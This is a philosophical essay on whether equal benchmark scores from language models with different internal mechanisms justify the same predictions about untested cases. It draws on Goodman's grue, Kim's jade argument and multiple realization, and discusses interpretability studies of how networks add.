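# What AI capability scores can predict when different mechanisms produce them: projectibility and the disjunctive-kind objection

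## Capability scores, capability labels and projectibility

Developers and outside evaluators test AI models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. People use a model's score to credit it with something general, such as "arithmetic" or "legal reasoning". A general term used this way is a capability label. It is useful mostly for prediction, since a law firm or a regulator cares less about the test than about cases the test left out. Philosophers of science call a regularity projectible when it can justify expectations about unobserved cases. For example, the fact that every emerald examined so far has been green gives some reason to expect that the next one will be green.

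Capability labels pose a problem because two models can earn the same score through different internal mechanisms. Philosophers of mind faced the same problem decades earlier. Functionalists classify mental states by what they do, not what they consist of, so they allow that a human and a very different creature could both be in pain through different mechanisms. Jaegwon Kim replied that a class of states with unlike mechanisms supports no general laws. If his reply carries over to AI, a label such as "arithmetic" may describe past test results well but be a poor guide to anything else.

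In a constructed example, two language models each score 90% on a test of adding whole numbers of two to four digits. The carrying model adds column by column from the right and carries a one whenever a column passes nine; its errors are slips in carrying out this procedure. The patchwork model has no general procedure and instead combines several heuristics: one works out the last digit, another estimates the size of the sum, and others retrieve sums that were common in the training data. An evaluator who has seen only the scores must predict how each model will do on eight-digit sums.

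An evaluator can estimate the carrying model's accuracy on eight-digit sums from its score. Suppose slips are independent and equally likely in every column, and the test questions average three columns. A score of 90% then implies an accuracy of about 96.5% per column, because 0.965 cubed is about 0.90. Expected accuracy over eight columns is 0.965 to the eighth power, or roughly 75%. This calculation doesn't work for the patchwork model. Few eight-digit sums are common enough in training data to retrieve, and a rough estimate of size leaves far more candidate answers open at eight digits than at three. Its accuracy might be close to zero. The evaluator therefore needs to know which model is which, but can't tell from the score because it is the same for both.

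Real systems make errors somewhat like the carrying model's. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that a large proportion of language models' mistakes in long addition fit two failures of the column procedure, shifting one number a few places out of line and mishandling the carry when a column sums to 9 or 10. A model that carried imperfectly would make such errors, but they do not prove that the models were carrying.

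### Score, label and prediction

A score records that a particular model, with a particular prompt and marking rule, answered 90% of these sums correctly, which would remain true even if the model never added again. When people apply the label "addition", they also claim that the model has something that underlies the answers and should show up elsewhere. A forecast for eight-digit sums is a further claim, about cases outside the record. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) traces these steps in a legal example. A base model does well on a benchmark, people read the score as evidence of general reasoning, and a firm then expects a product built on the model to draft sound memos. The score records only the benchmark responses. People usually use the label to justify the expectation about the product, but the label comes with no sample of cases, no measured outcome and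 no statement of the conditions under which it should hold.

A prediction's target is the unobserved case it is about. For the two adders, the target might be an untested task, such as eight-digit sums or short sums within a word problem. It might be the model's behavior after an intervention, if engineers retrain it on tax forms, compress it or disable some of its components and want to know whether it will still add. Or it might be a future model, if the developer plans a successor and customers ask whether that one will add too. A single score can support a prediction about one of these targets but not another. The carrying model and the patchwork model might do equally well on the next thousand three-digit sums but perform differently after an intervention, since damage to the carrying step would spoil every sum that needs a carry, while the loss of one heuristic would spoil only the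 sums that relied on it.

### What it is for a model to have a capability

It helps to know what makes a capability label true before asking what it predicts. Harding and Sharadin give the most developed answer in these sources in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They begin by rejecting the idea that a benchmark score defines a capability. Most capabilities that people ask about have no benchmark. Where a benchmark exists, it tests the capability in one particular way, which may differ from what matters when the model is used.

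Harding and Sharadin's account of capability has to meet several demands. Success must be reliable, because a program that emits random text has some chance of producing any correct answer, and nobody would say it can do arithmetic. The account must also separate competence from performance, because the same model often fails under one prompt and succeeds under another. Finally, success must not be a coincidence. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries without error because he has seen all of these vases before and memorised their labels. He is recognising individual vases rather than detecting forgeries. In their example for language models, a user instructs the model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer is correct, but it is no evidence that the model can add.

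They meet these demands by adapting the old idea that a person can do whatever she would succeed at if she tried. In their version, a model "tries" to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, which implies no will or intention. The model can do X if and only if there are background conditions, such as a prompt format and a method of sampling outputs, in which it reliably succeeds at X whenever it "tries". The account is relative to a chosen way of posing questions and counting successes.

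Harding and Sharadin also give a behavioural test for trying. The output should change when the tester alters something relevant to the task and stay the same when the alteration is irrelevant. If the model is adding 23 and 34, then changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but rephrasing the problem as "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model that outputs 57 only because the user told it to fails the first half of the test. An evaluator discards the outputs that fail and measures how often the rest are correct. A wrong answer can pass the test, because a model may try to add and get the sum wrong.

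If 90% counts as reliable, both constructed adders have the capability of adding two- to four-digit numbers, because each changes its answer when the digits change and keeps it when only the wording does. The patchwork model's reliance on heuristics doesn't disqualify it. Harding and Sharadin accept that Kevin could detect forgeries with a rule of thumb if it gave the right answer for every vase. They call a success coincidental only if the shortcut would give a wrong answer in some possible case. Whether a model has the capability therefore depends on the range of cases, which the label "addition" doesn't specify. The patchwork model can add short numbers, but it probably cannot add whole numbers in general.

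A narrow ability may be all a user needs. Kevin could work for an auctioneer who deals only in vases Kevin has memorised, and the patchwork model could total small invoices. But even if the narrow label is true of the model, we can't infer whether it can add eight-digit numbers. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their test cannot separate two capabilities that never differ in behaviour, and that any body of behavioural evidence is compatible with more than one explanation of the outputs. They think evaluators may have to examine the model's internals in hard cases.

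### Goodman's riddle and Kim's definition

A description can be true of every past case and still be a poor guide to new ones. Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem in the late 1940s with an invented predicate, "grue". For some future date t, a thing is grue if it is examined before t and is green, or is not examined before t and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and, because t is in the future, also grue. The observations therefore fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first generalization implies that an emerald not examined before t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. Everyone expects it to be green, and Goodman asked what justifies that expectation when the evidence fits both generalizations.

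An obvious objection to "grue" is that its definition mentions a date. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Projectibility* entry gives two replies. First, some respectable concepts also mention a time, such as cosmology's concept of an event within 30 milliseconds of the big bang. Second, people who had grown up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green) would find "green" the odd one, because they would have to define it as grue if examined before t, otherwise bleen. We therefore can't tell from the form of the words which predicate to trust.

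Goodman's own answer was entrenchment. People have used "green" in many past predictions that came out right, and nobody has used "grue" that way. This describes how people choose between predicates, but it offers little help with a new predicate and does not explain why the old ones worked. Reynolds does not treat entrenchment as sufficient and notes that other philosophers put more weight on background theory and causal structure. The capability label "arithmetic" is highly entrenched, but the predictions that entrenched it were about schoolchildren, clerks and calculating machines. A clerk who can add four-digit numbers can nearly always add eight-digit ones, with a few more slips. Whether the same prediction holds for a language model depends on whether the model resembles the clerk in whatever made the old predictions succeed.

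The riddle also arises in curve fitting, because many different curves pass through any finite set of points. For example, *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) fitted a single formula to the accuracy of several language models as the numbers to be added grew longer. The Flash and DeepSeek models followed it. Gemini Pro's errors were erratic, and the paper's suggested explanation is that Pro may use different algorithms at different lengths. When the prompt forced every model to work digit by digit with one specified algorithm, all three followed the curve. The evidence for switching is indirect, since it comes from the model's answers and not its internals. If the explanation is right, Pro's accuracy at one length poorly predicted its accuracy at another because its algorithm had changed.

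In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), Kim's working definition is that a generalization of the form "all Fs are G" is projectible if observing Fs that are G can strengthen one's credence that the next F will be G. He contrasts this with "all the coins in my pockets are copper", which a person can verify completely by emptying the pockets, but which gives no reason to think that a coin found in the street is copper. A score on an arithmetic benchmark resembles the claim about the coins. Marking every answer establishes the score, but taken purely as a record, it implies nothing about a sum that was not on the test. It can support a prediction about that sum only on the assumption that the tested and untested sums belong together. Kim attacks that kind of assumption with the example of jade, a name for two different minerals.

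Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, restates the definition with a low threshold: finding that an A is a B must give at least a little justification for believing that the next A is a B. He then points out that the term is ambiguous. Projectibility usually concerns what a person is justified in believing, which depends on what the person knows. Kim's argument depends on an objective notion, on which the observations support the expectation to some degree whether or not anyone is aware of it. The two readings give different results for the two adders. An evaluator who knows only the scores has the same justification for a forecast about either model. Objectively, the short sums support expecting about 75% at eight digits from the carrying model, but they support hardly any expectation about the patchwork model. Examining the mechanism can bring the evaluator's justified belief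 closer to what the observations objectively support.

### Predicates, hypotheses and single inferences

Davidson argued in *Mental Events* that lawlikeness, which he also took to come in degrees, belongs to a hypothesis as a whole, because it depends on how the predicates are paired. Goodman's example suggests instead that the fault lies in the predicate "grue", which is unfit for projection, while "green" is fit. Davidson defined an "emerire" as an emerald examined before t, or otherwise a sapphire. "All emerires are grue" then follows from two ordinary generalizations, that emeralds are green and that sapphires are blue. An emerire examined before t is an emerald, so it is green and therefore grue. Any other emerire is a sapphire, so it is blue and therefore also grue. Davidson saw no reason to deny that this generalization is lawlike, so "grue" suits emerires even though it does not suit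 emeralds.

Davidson's verdict on the emerires is open to doubt. Every emerire examined before t is an emerald, and green emeralds give no reason to expect that a sapphire will be blue. People believe the generalization because they already know about sapphires. "All emerires are grue" is not projectible by Kim's definition, because the emerires examined so far do not raise credence that the next one after t will be grue. Davidson is still right, more broadly, that a predicate can be a good basis for one prediction and a bad basis for another. For example, "scores 90% on short addition" may be a good basis for predicting "will get the next three-digit sum right" and a bad one for predicting "will get the next eight-digit sum right". But the emerires also show that how well instances support a prediction depends on which ones someone has observed and which one comes next, as well as on how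 well the predicates match.

Reynolds builds that into the definition. A projection, in his usage, extends an interpretation, prediction or explanation from specified observations to unobserved cases, and projectibility concerns whether that one extension has warrant, given a declared target and use. What has projectibility, or lacks it, is "this result, to these unobserved cases, under these conditions". It makes no sense on this view to call a benchmark projectible and stop there. The result on short sums may strongly support a forecast for further short sums from the same generator and leave the forecast for eight digits unresolved. (Reynolds's larger concern is with chains of such inferences, each sound by itself.)

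This definition is more useful for benchmark results because it requires the evaluator to name the target. But people use general labels so that they don't have to argue for each prediction separately. If every inference needs its own justification, the label "arithmetic" seems to be of little use. Kim's question of whether a class is unified enough to support laws is in effect the question of whether a label can ever make those separate arguments unnecessary.

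### Rival labels for one result

Ordinary capability labels can raise the same problem as "green" and "grue", even though they don't mention dates. Reynolds gives the example of a model that does well on a legal benchmark in which every question comes with the texts needed to answer it. The result equally fits the labels "general legal reasoning", "answering legal questions from supplied texts" and "recognizing patterns in questions drawn from familiar sources". All three labels fit every item in the test, but they imply different predictions when a lawyer asks for a memo that requires finding the current law, comparing sources and citing them. Adding a thousand more questions of the same type would raise confidence in the score but would not favour any of the three labels.

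Several labels also compete to describe the adders: "adds whole numbers", "adds whole numbers of up to four digits" and "adds where its heuristics happen to agree". Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, make a similar point with a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. In the puzzle, someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Her past answers fit both addition and "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125, and a sceptic asks what in her past use made that the right answer instead of 5. Barman and colleagues replace her past answers with a model's training data. They add that a test on unfamiliar inputs does not solve the puzzle, since it only supplies another finite set of answers.

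The sceptical argument on its own cannot help us choose between the two models, because it applies equally to the carrying model, the patchwork model and human adders. Kripke's answer for humans was that a community keeps correcting its members' use of "plus". Barman and colleagues observe that a model at test time faces only a fixed set of past judgments, and they concede that the community's practice determines which answers are correct without revealing what capacity produces them. Their experiments do more to distinguish the rival labels. Models trained on addition score near the maximum on numbers no longer than those in their training examples, but their scores fall sharply on longer numbers, as the label "adds numbers of up to the trained length" would predict.

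Such evidence bears on the choice between the rival labels because they imply different results. Reynolds lists four usual sources of warrant for a projection. The evaluator can sample the target directly, here by setting some eight-digit sums. She can vary a feature she suspects matters while holding fixed the features that the claim specifies as constant. She can draw on background knowledge of which differences are likely to matter, including knowledge of the mechanism. Or she can repeat the test on a new family of questions, or on another line of models, to see whether the regularity holds.

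Barman and colleagues used deliberate variation to test two open-weight Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 214 pairs of school word problems. The problems in each pair shared a formula but differed in story and numbers. When the models solved the second problem of each pair directly, the larger scored 91.6% and the smaller 90.2%. The researchers then had each model write out the formula for the first problem and apply its own formula to the second. The larger model scored 86.9% and the smaller 72.0%, so the gap grew from 1.4 points to about 15. An evaluator who had only the direct scores would have had no reason to expect this. The result is an actual case of nearly equal scores that support different predictions. It does not show how the models work internally, because applying a formula on request is also a behaviour.

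In another experiment, Barman and colleagues gave the models the rule for addition in the prompt and asked them to carry it out digit by digit, writing down every intermediate state. The larger Qwen3 model correctly added 90 of 100 pairs of five-digit numbers but only 39 of 100 pairs of 35-digit numbers. When the researchers checked the intermediate states, they found that the model had executed the rule correctly for only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums. In the other 66 cases, the steps it wrote down were wrong, so something other than a faithful execution of the rule must have produced the sum.

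## Multiple realization: one capability, different mechanisms

The larger Qwen3 model may therefore have had more than one way of reaching a correct sum. Philosophers call this multiple realization, which occurs when different systems, or one system on different occasions, have the same property through relevantly different mechanisms, called realizers. It is difficult to say which differences are relevant, but not all of them can be. No two brains or trained networks are alike in every detail, so if every difference counted, every capability would be multiply realized.

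### From pain to capability labels

Hilary Putnam brought multiple realization into the philosophy of mind in 1967, as an objection to the theory that every type of mental state is a type of brain state. On that theory, a single physical-chemical state must occur in every creature that is in pain, whether mammal, reptile or mollusc, and in no creature that cannot feel pain. Putnam allowed that evolution might have produced the same state in all these creatures, but thought it very unlikely. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* observes that Putnam claims in this argument only that pain is correlated with several physical states. The notion of realization came with functionalism, the theory Putnam proposed in place of the brain-state theory.

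A functional description lists a system's inputs, outputs and internal states, and specifies how they lead to one another. Putnam's model was the instruction table of an abstract computer, with entries such as "in state 13, given input 7, produce output 32 and go to state 3". A physical system realizes the description if its states correspond to the listed ones and follow one another in the same pattern. The table doesn't specify what the states are made of, so neurons and silicon chips could both realize the same description.

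The capability label "adds whole numbers" specifies inputs and outputs but no internal states. The carrying model and the patchwork model both fit it for short sums, but only the carrying model would fit a table that included a state for "carry a one". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* reports a warning from Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro that two systems can behave identically in the same circumstances without sharing a psychological function. Because capability labels describe only behaviour, they allow for a wider range of mechanisms than Putnam's functional states did.

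Jerry Fodor extended Putnam's argument in 1974 to other sciences, such as economics. He argued that every event economists study may be a physical event, even if the kinds of event in their theories don't each match a single physical kind. Later writers added that realizers can also vary within one system. Ronald Endicott pointed to the brain's plasticity, which lets different neural structures serve the same function in one person after an injury or during development. Terence Horgan suggested that a mental state might have several realizers in one person at a single moment.

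Variation within a model is harder for an evaluator to handle than variation between models. If each model consistently uses one mechanism, she can study each once and interpret its score accordingly. But if a model switches between mechanisms, as Gemini Pro may do when the numbers get longer, its next answer may come from a different mechanism than its past answers did.

### When does a difference count?

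Polger and Shapiro offer a test in the Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017). Things of types A and B are multiple realizers of a kind if they meet four conditions:

- one system of classification puts As and Bs in the same kind;
- another system of classification puts them in different kinds;
- the features that separate them in the second system are among those that earn them their shared place in the first;
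- the difference between them goes beyond the ordinary variation among members of the shared kind.

Their example is a digital and an analogue watch. Both are watches, but a jeweller would repair them differently, and the parts that need different repairs are the ones that keep the time. Two analogue watches with minute hands of slightly different lengths are not a case of multiple realization because the difference is too small. An analogue watch and an hourglass are not a case either, because an hourglass is too unlike a watch to belong to the same kind. Polger and Shapiro add in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence* that two crows do not have different realizers of "wing" just because one has more feathers.

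An engineer can copy a network and shuffle the neurons within a layer, moving each neuron's connections along with it. The copy computes exactly the same function, but it is not a second realizer, because the order of the neurons does nothing to explain how either network gets its answers. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that the numbering of comparable components within a layer of a language model is arbitrary. Deleting neuron 17 would affect the two networks differently, but only because "17" refers to a different neuron in each. Deleting a neuron identified by its connections would have the same effect on both.

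Suppose instead that two networks share a design and training data but start from different random weights, which programmers set with a number called a seed. Training will usually leave them with different final weights. The test can't settle such cases in general, because the difference in weights might not matter to how the networks do the task, or the networks might have learned different procedures. Researchers have to examine the networks' internals to find out which.

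Networks with different architectures, meaning different kinds of parts or connections, can behave identically. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs one network whose units feed back into one another and another in which signals only travel forward. At a fixed delay after the input, the two give every output with the same probability, so no number of input-output trials at that delay can distinguish them. Recording from one internal unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials. This pair passes Polger and Shapiro's test because the route from input to output differs and explains the shared behaviour in each case. A difference in architecture alone would not be enough. Shapiro points out that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one remove corks in the same way, so the difference in metal does not make them different realizations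 of a corkscrew.

Whether memorizing and computing realize the same capability depends on how the capability is labelled. Suppose one network stores the answer to every sum of two-digit numbers and another works the answers out. If the label is "adds two-digit numbers", they are as clear a case of multiple realization as the watches. But if it is "adds whole numbers", the network with the stored answers lacks the capability, so the two have no shared property to realize. Polger and Shapiro reason this way about a well-known experiment in which researchers redirected nerve fibres from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The ferrets could still see, but much less well than normal ferrets, and Polger and Shapiro conclude that the two groups did not share one visual capacity. Shapiro has used such cases to build a general dilemma for functionalists.

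In an exchange with Polger and Shapiro, Kenneth Aizawa objected that the ferrets are an unpromising example and proposed the reflex that keeps images steady on the retina when the head moves. The head grows between infancy and adulthood, so the mechanism has to keep changing for the result to stay the same. Polger and Shapiro replied that multiple realization is supposed to prevent the reduction of one science to another, and that nobody has thought this sort of variation does so. Their standard of relevance therefore comes from a debate about how the sciences are related. An evaluator has a different purpose. Two networks that reach the same accuracy through different adjustments might react very differently to the loss of a component, and if she has to predict that reaction, the adjustments are relevant.

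### The cat at the door

Kozzy Voudouris uses a cat that George Romanes described in 1892 to show how mechanisms bear on prediction. The cat would spring at the handle below a door's thumb-latch, hang on with one forepaw, press the latch with the other, and push at the doorpost with her hind legs until the door opened. Her success with this door is consistent with three explanations. She may have understood how the latch worked, imitated people, as Romanes suggested, or hit on the movements by trial and error.

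These explanations predict different behaviour on other doors. A cat that understood latches could probably open one of a slightly different design. A cat that imitated people would first need to see a person open it. A cat that had learned by trial and error would probably fail if the design changed at all, and if she had come to associate the movements with the door's colour, she might fail after it was repainted. On the familiar door, though, she might succeed as often as a cat that understood latches.

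Some early results with large language models followed the same pattern. Researchers gave models a story in which a character reads the label "chocolate" on a bag full of popcorn but doesn't look inside. Several models correctly answered that she believes the bag contains chocolate. When another study made the bag transparent, so that the character could see the popcorn, the models still answered chocolate. Voudouris suggests that the original test materials may have been in their training data. If so, the models had learned the answer to one particular story, as the trial-and-error cat had learned to open one particular door.

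### How networks add

The best-studied case in neural networks is modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add on a clock with 59 hours, and described two algorithms in networks that got every answer right. Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers around a circle. The "clock" algorithm adds the angles of the two numbers and reads the answer from the total. The "pizza" algorithm finds the point midway between the two numbers, which usually lies inside the circle. On an ordinary clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 is in the direction of 2, and so is the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 8 and 8 is 8 itself, directly opposite 2. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible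 answer has its own line, so the network can get the answer from the slice of the pizza that contains the midpoint.

The pizza algorithm works poorly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 12 and 6, although the sums are 8 and 6. The formula for the network's confidence in the right answer therefore has an extra factor that shrinks toward zero as the numbers approach opposite points. The trained networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so a pair that is opposite on one circle is not opposite on another.

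The algorithms behaved differently when Zhong and colleagues reduced the networks' representations of numbers to a few circles. With three circles left, their example clock network still scored 100%, while their example pizza network scored 91.4%. With one circle, the pizza network scored 32.8%, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain distances between the two numbers. Which algorithm a network learned depended largely on its design. Networks that made full use of attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different positions in a text, tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those with weakened attention tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Some networks seemed to mix the two.

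Later work has disputed how different the algorithms are. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clock networks, pizza networks and simpler networks without attention all follow one template, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem can be used to recover a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. In the trained networks, each neuron's response rises and falls in a regular wave as the numbers increase, and the neuron is active for a group of candidate answers that includes the right one. Neurons with waves of other frequencies select other groups, and the right answer is the one candidate in all the groups. The match with the theorem is only approximate,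 because the theorem divides a problem using the factors of the modulus, and 59 is prime.

The researchers tested this account on networks of one to four layers, with many training settings and clock sizes. Across a wide range of settings, they could replace the neurons' responses with fitted waves and keep accuracy at 100%, although the deeper layers of networks with attention needed a more complicated wave. They compared the template to a standard graph-search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. On this view, the clock and the pizza realize the same algorithm in different ways, and that algorithm in turn realizes modular addition.

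In December 2025, several of the same researchers examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) reports that the supposed clock and the supposed pizza arrange pairs of numbers in the same shape, a flat disc. Both also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had taken to be the mark of the pizza. The paper concludes that the clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in such networks. A network that received its two inputs side by side instead arranged the pairs on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The shared disc is good evidence against two wholly separate algorithms, but the gap between 91.4% and 100% after the intervention remains, so anyone predicting its effect would still want to know which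 network she had.

These networks learned only modular addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied ordinary sums in three mid-sized language models. They found that the models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that circles as it climbs, and they argue that the models add by combining two helices, much as the clock algorithm does. Intervening on the helix changed the models' answers, so it plays a causal role in producing them. The three models therefore probably share a realizer. This finding is harder to reconcile with the Qwen3 experiment, in which wrong steps accompanied correct sums, unless a model can add internally by one method while writing out another.

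### Seeds, sizes and families

A change of random seed is the smallest difference two training runs can have. Researchers often study the variation it causes in Pythia, a family of open language models released in versions from several seeds, with copies saved throughout training. Trott compared nine seeds of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, at 16 points in training. He looked for attention heads that drew mainly on the preceding word or piece of a word. To find them, he ran the models on ten English stories of about a thousand words each and measured how much attention every head gave to the preceding position.

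These heads appeared at nearly the same time in every model, after about a thousand training steps, or two billion tokens. Their development curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. The heads developed slightly earlier and more sharply in larger models. Their location was less consistent. Even in the smallest model, they emerged in the third layer for some seeds and in the fourth for others. Trott identified the heads by where their attention went and did not test what they contributed to the models' predictions. His results therefore show a regularity in how a component develops, but not whether it does the same work in each model.

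He and colleagues did test what heads contribute, using ten runs of the 160-million-parameter Pythia that differed only in seed. The model had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. They ran the model on one sentence while replacing the outputs of selected heads with those from a second sentence, in which the other person gives the drink. If the model then favoured the second sentence's answer, the selected heads carried the answer. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if the replacement had this effect on more than 90% of sentence pairs.

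All ten runs were between 91% and 99% accurate. One head was sufficient in two runs, four runs needed two heads, and three runs needed three. In the remaining run, no pair was enough, and the smallest sufficient set found had five heads. These counts do not show that the runs use different algorithms, because five heads might together do what one head does in another run. But replacing the single best head controlled the answer on 99.4% of sentence pairs in one run and on 23.6% in another. An engineer who generalized from the first of these runs to the second would be badly wrong about the effect of replacing one head.

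The mechanism also changed within a single run. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training. Over the same period, the share of sentence pairs on which the model's best head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. Almost none of this change was visible in the accuracy. It is the variation over time that Endicott described in brains.

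Models with larger differences can still share an algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a way to test whether two models work alike without first describing how either works. They make variants of each model by altering parts that don't affect the task, and check whether one model's internal representations resemble the other's as closely as they resemble those of its own variants. A score near 1 means the comparison can't distinguish the two models. When completing sentences with a name, models in the GPT-2 and Pythia families scored 0.73 and 0.92 on average against members of their own family, but only 0.13 across families. The Pythia models ranged from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, so a large difference in size mattered less than the difference in family.

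Model size did make a difference in *Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025), a study of words with more than one meaning. In "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", the adjective settles whether "lamb" is food or an animal. The researchers found attention heads in two Pythia models that link the noun to the adjective. They then put "kind of" between the two words, or had a verb settle the meaning instead. In the 14-million-parameter model, the heads mostly stopped making the link, while several heads in the 410-million-parameter model kept making it. The larger model was also much better at the task to begin with, so this is not a case of equal scores from different mechanisms.

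### The grain of description

The number of realizers researchers find for a capability depends partly on how much detail they use to describe the capability and its mechanism. In 1999, William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale argued that Putnam's followers describe mental states coarsely, so that an octopus and a human can share one, but describe brains finely, so that small differences create new types. They claimed that the apparent multiple realization disappears when both are described at the same level of detail. Polger and Shapiro's judgments have shifted similarly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 2012 they denied that camera eyes and the compound eyes of insects are different realizers of one kind, but in 2016 they accepted it.

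Sun and Toneva's experiments give a numerical example of the effect of grain. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and built 100 networks for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. Four of the algorithms sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. Their test could distinguish all six, but the different sorting algorithms had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another and only 0.01 to the counting algorithms. One could reasonably count either six realizers of the task here or two.

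Some researchers would settle the matter by choosing the description that holds most widely. But a description becomes general by leaving out details, and a particular prediction may depend on those details. *Position* (2026), a paper on the study of training, says that researchers who find a mechanism in one model usually don't know whether it exists in a larger model or one trained from another seed. It calls for descriptions abstract enough to stay the same across such changes. McCracken and colleagues' template is one such description, and it is useful for predicting what the next network trained on modular addition will learn.

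Mark Couch noticed a related ambiguity in Polger and Shapiro's test. Sometimes they let the sciences decide which differences are relevant, and sometimes they call a difference relevant if it helps to explain how the function is performed. AI researchers have no settled classification of mechanisms to defer to, so an evaluator has to judge relevance by what she wants to explain or predict. She can ignore how many heads carry the answer if she is forecasting more answers from the same finished Pythia run on the same kind of sentence, but she needs to know how many there are and where they are to forecast what happens when someone replaces one. If she wants to predict when the heads that Trott studied will appear in a new Pythia run, their timing in earlier runs will help her more than their final locations.

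## The disjunctive-kind argument, from jade to capability labels

An evaluator who asks which differences in mechanism matter to her prediction assumes that her results for the models she has tested are evidence about the others. Kim argued that this assumption is false for some classes. If the members of a class work in sufficiently different ways, finding a property in some of them gives no reason to expect it in the rest.

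Kim developed the argument in reply to Putnam and Fodor, who had concluded from multiple realization that pain cannot be identical to any physical kind. A defender of the brain-state theory could answer that pain is identical to a disjunctive property, that of having the human realizer, or the reptilian one, or the Martian one, and so on. Putnam dismissed this answer without explaining why. Fodor argued that kinds are what scientific laws are about, and that a disjunction of unlike kinds is not itself a kind. Kim noticed that this reasoning is nearly circular, because it excludes disjunctions from laws on the grounds that they are not kinds, and denies that they are kinds on the grounds that they are unfit for laws. He found an independent reason for excluding them in projectibility, but it also counted against Fodor.

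### Jade and cheap confirmation

People once took jade to be a single mineral, but it is two, jadeite and nephrite, which have different molecular structures. Kim considers the generalization "jade is green", which combines two laws, that jadeite is green and that nephrite is green. The generalization resembles a law in one respect, because it supports claims about what would have happened. If a given stone had been jade, it would have been either jadeite or nephrite, and green in both cases.

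But suppose someone rechecks the records of millions of green samples and discovers that every one was jadeite. The records still describe millions of pieces of green jade without exception, but they are no longer good evidence that jade is green, because they provide strong evidence about jadeite and none about nephrite. Kim concludes that "jade is green" is not projectible and that jade is a disjunctive kind.

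Kim also gives a general argument, which Block illustrates with a medical example. Suppose doctors have recorded 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis whom ibuprofen helped, and none whom it failed to help. Everyone with arthritis also has "arthritis or lupus", so each record is also a positive instance of the generalization that ibuprofen helps people with arthritis or lupus. If positive instances confirm this generalization as they confirm ordinary ones, it is well confirmed. It logically implies that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, and whatever follows from a well-confirmed statement should have some confirmation too. The doctors would then have evidence about lupus without having examined anyone who had it. They could get evidence about any other disease in the same way, by putting its name after "or". Kim considers this procedure too easy and illegitimate, and he blocks it by denying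 that instances confirm a generalization about a disjunction of unlike kinds.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example in which the conclusion is plainly false. Observations of sexually active men confirm that no sexually active man becomes pregnant. These men are also sexually active adults, so by the same reasoning the observations would confirm that no sexually active adult becomes pregnant, and therefore that no sexually active woman does.

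Block rejects the looser principle that any evidence for a statement is also evidence for whatever it implies, because it leads to absurdity. If a theory gains support from each observation it predicts, so does the theory joined to an arbitrary claim, since the pair predicts the same observation. Under the looser principle, the observation would then support the arbitrary claim. Block therefore holds that evidence must bear on all of a generalization to confirm it well. He admits that this requirement brings his principle close to the conclusion it is meant to establish, because the arthritis records clearly bear on only part of "arthritis or lupus". So the formal argument adds little to the judgment that patients with one disease provide no evidence about patients with the other.

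One objection is that any class can be described with an "or". Every emerald is either African or non-African, so if disjunctions were unprojectible, "emeralds are green" would not be projectible either. Kim replies that there is nothing wrong with the word "or". African and non-African emeralds are alike in the ways that matter to their colour, so the disjunctive phrase is only a long name for a single kind. Jadeite and nephrite lack this similarity, even though they share the short name "jade". Similarly, "carrying models released on weekdays or at weekends" describes a uniform class of adders, although the word "adder" may cover very different models.

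The drawback of this reply is that the form of a description can no longer show whether a class is disjunctive in the harmful sense. To decide that, we have to know which members are alike. For minerals, we can learn this from chemistry, because microstructure determines and explains properties such as colour and hardness. Kim's argument can be extended to other classes only if something determines and explains their members' properties in the same way.

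### From jade to pain

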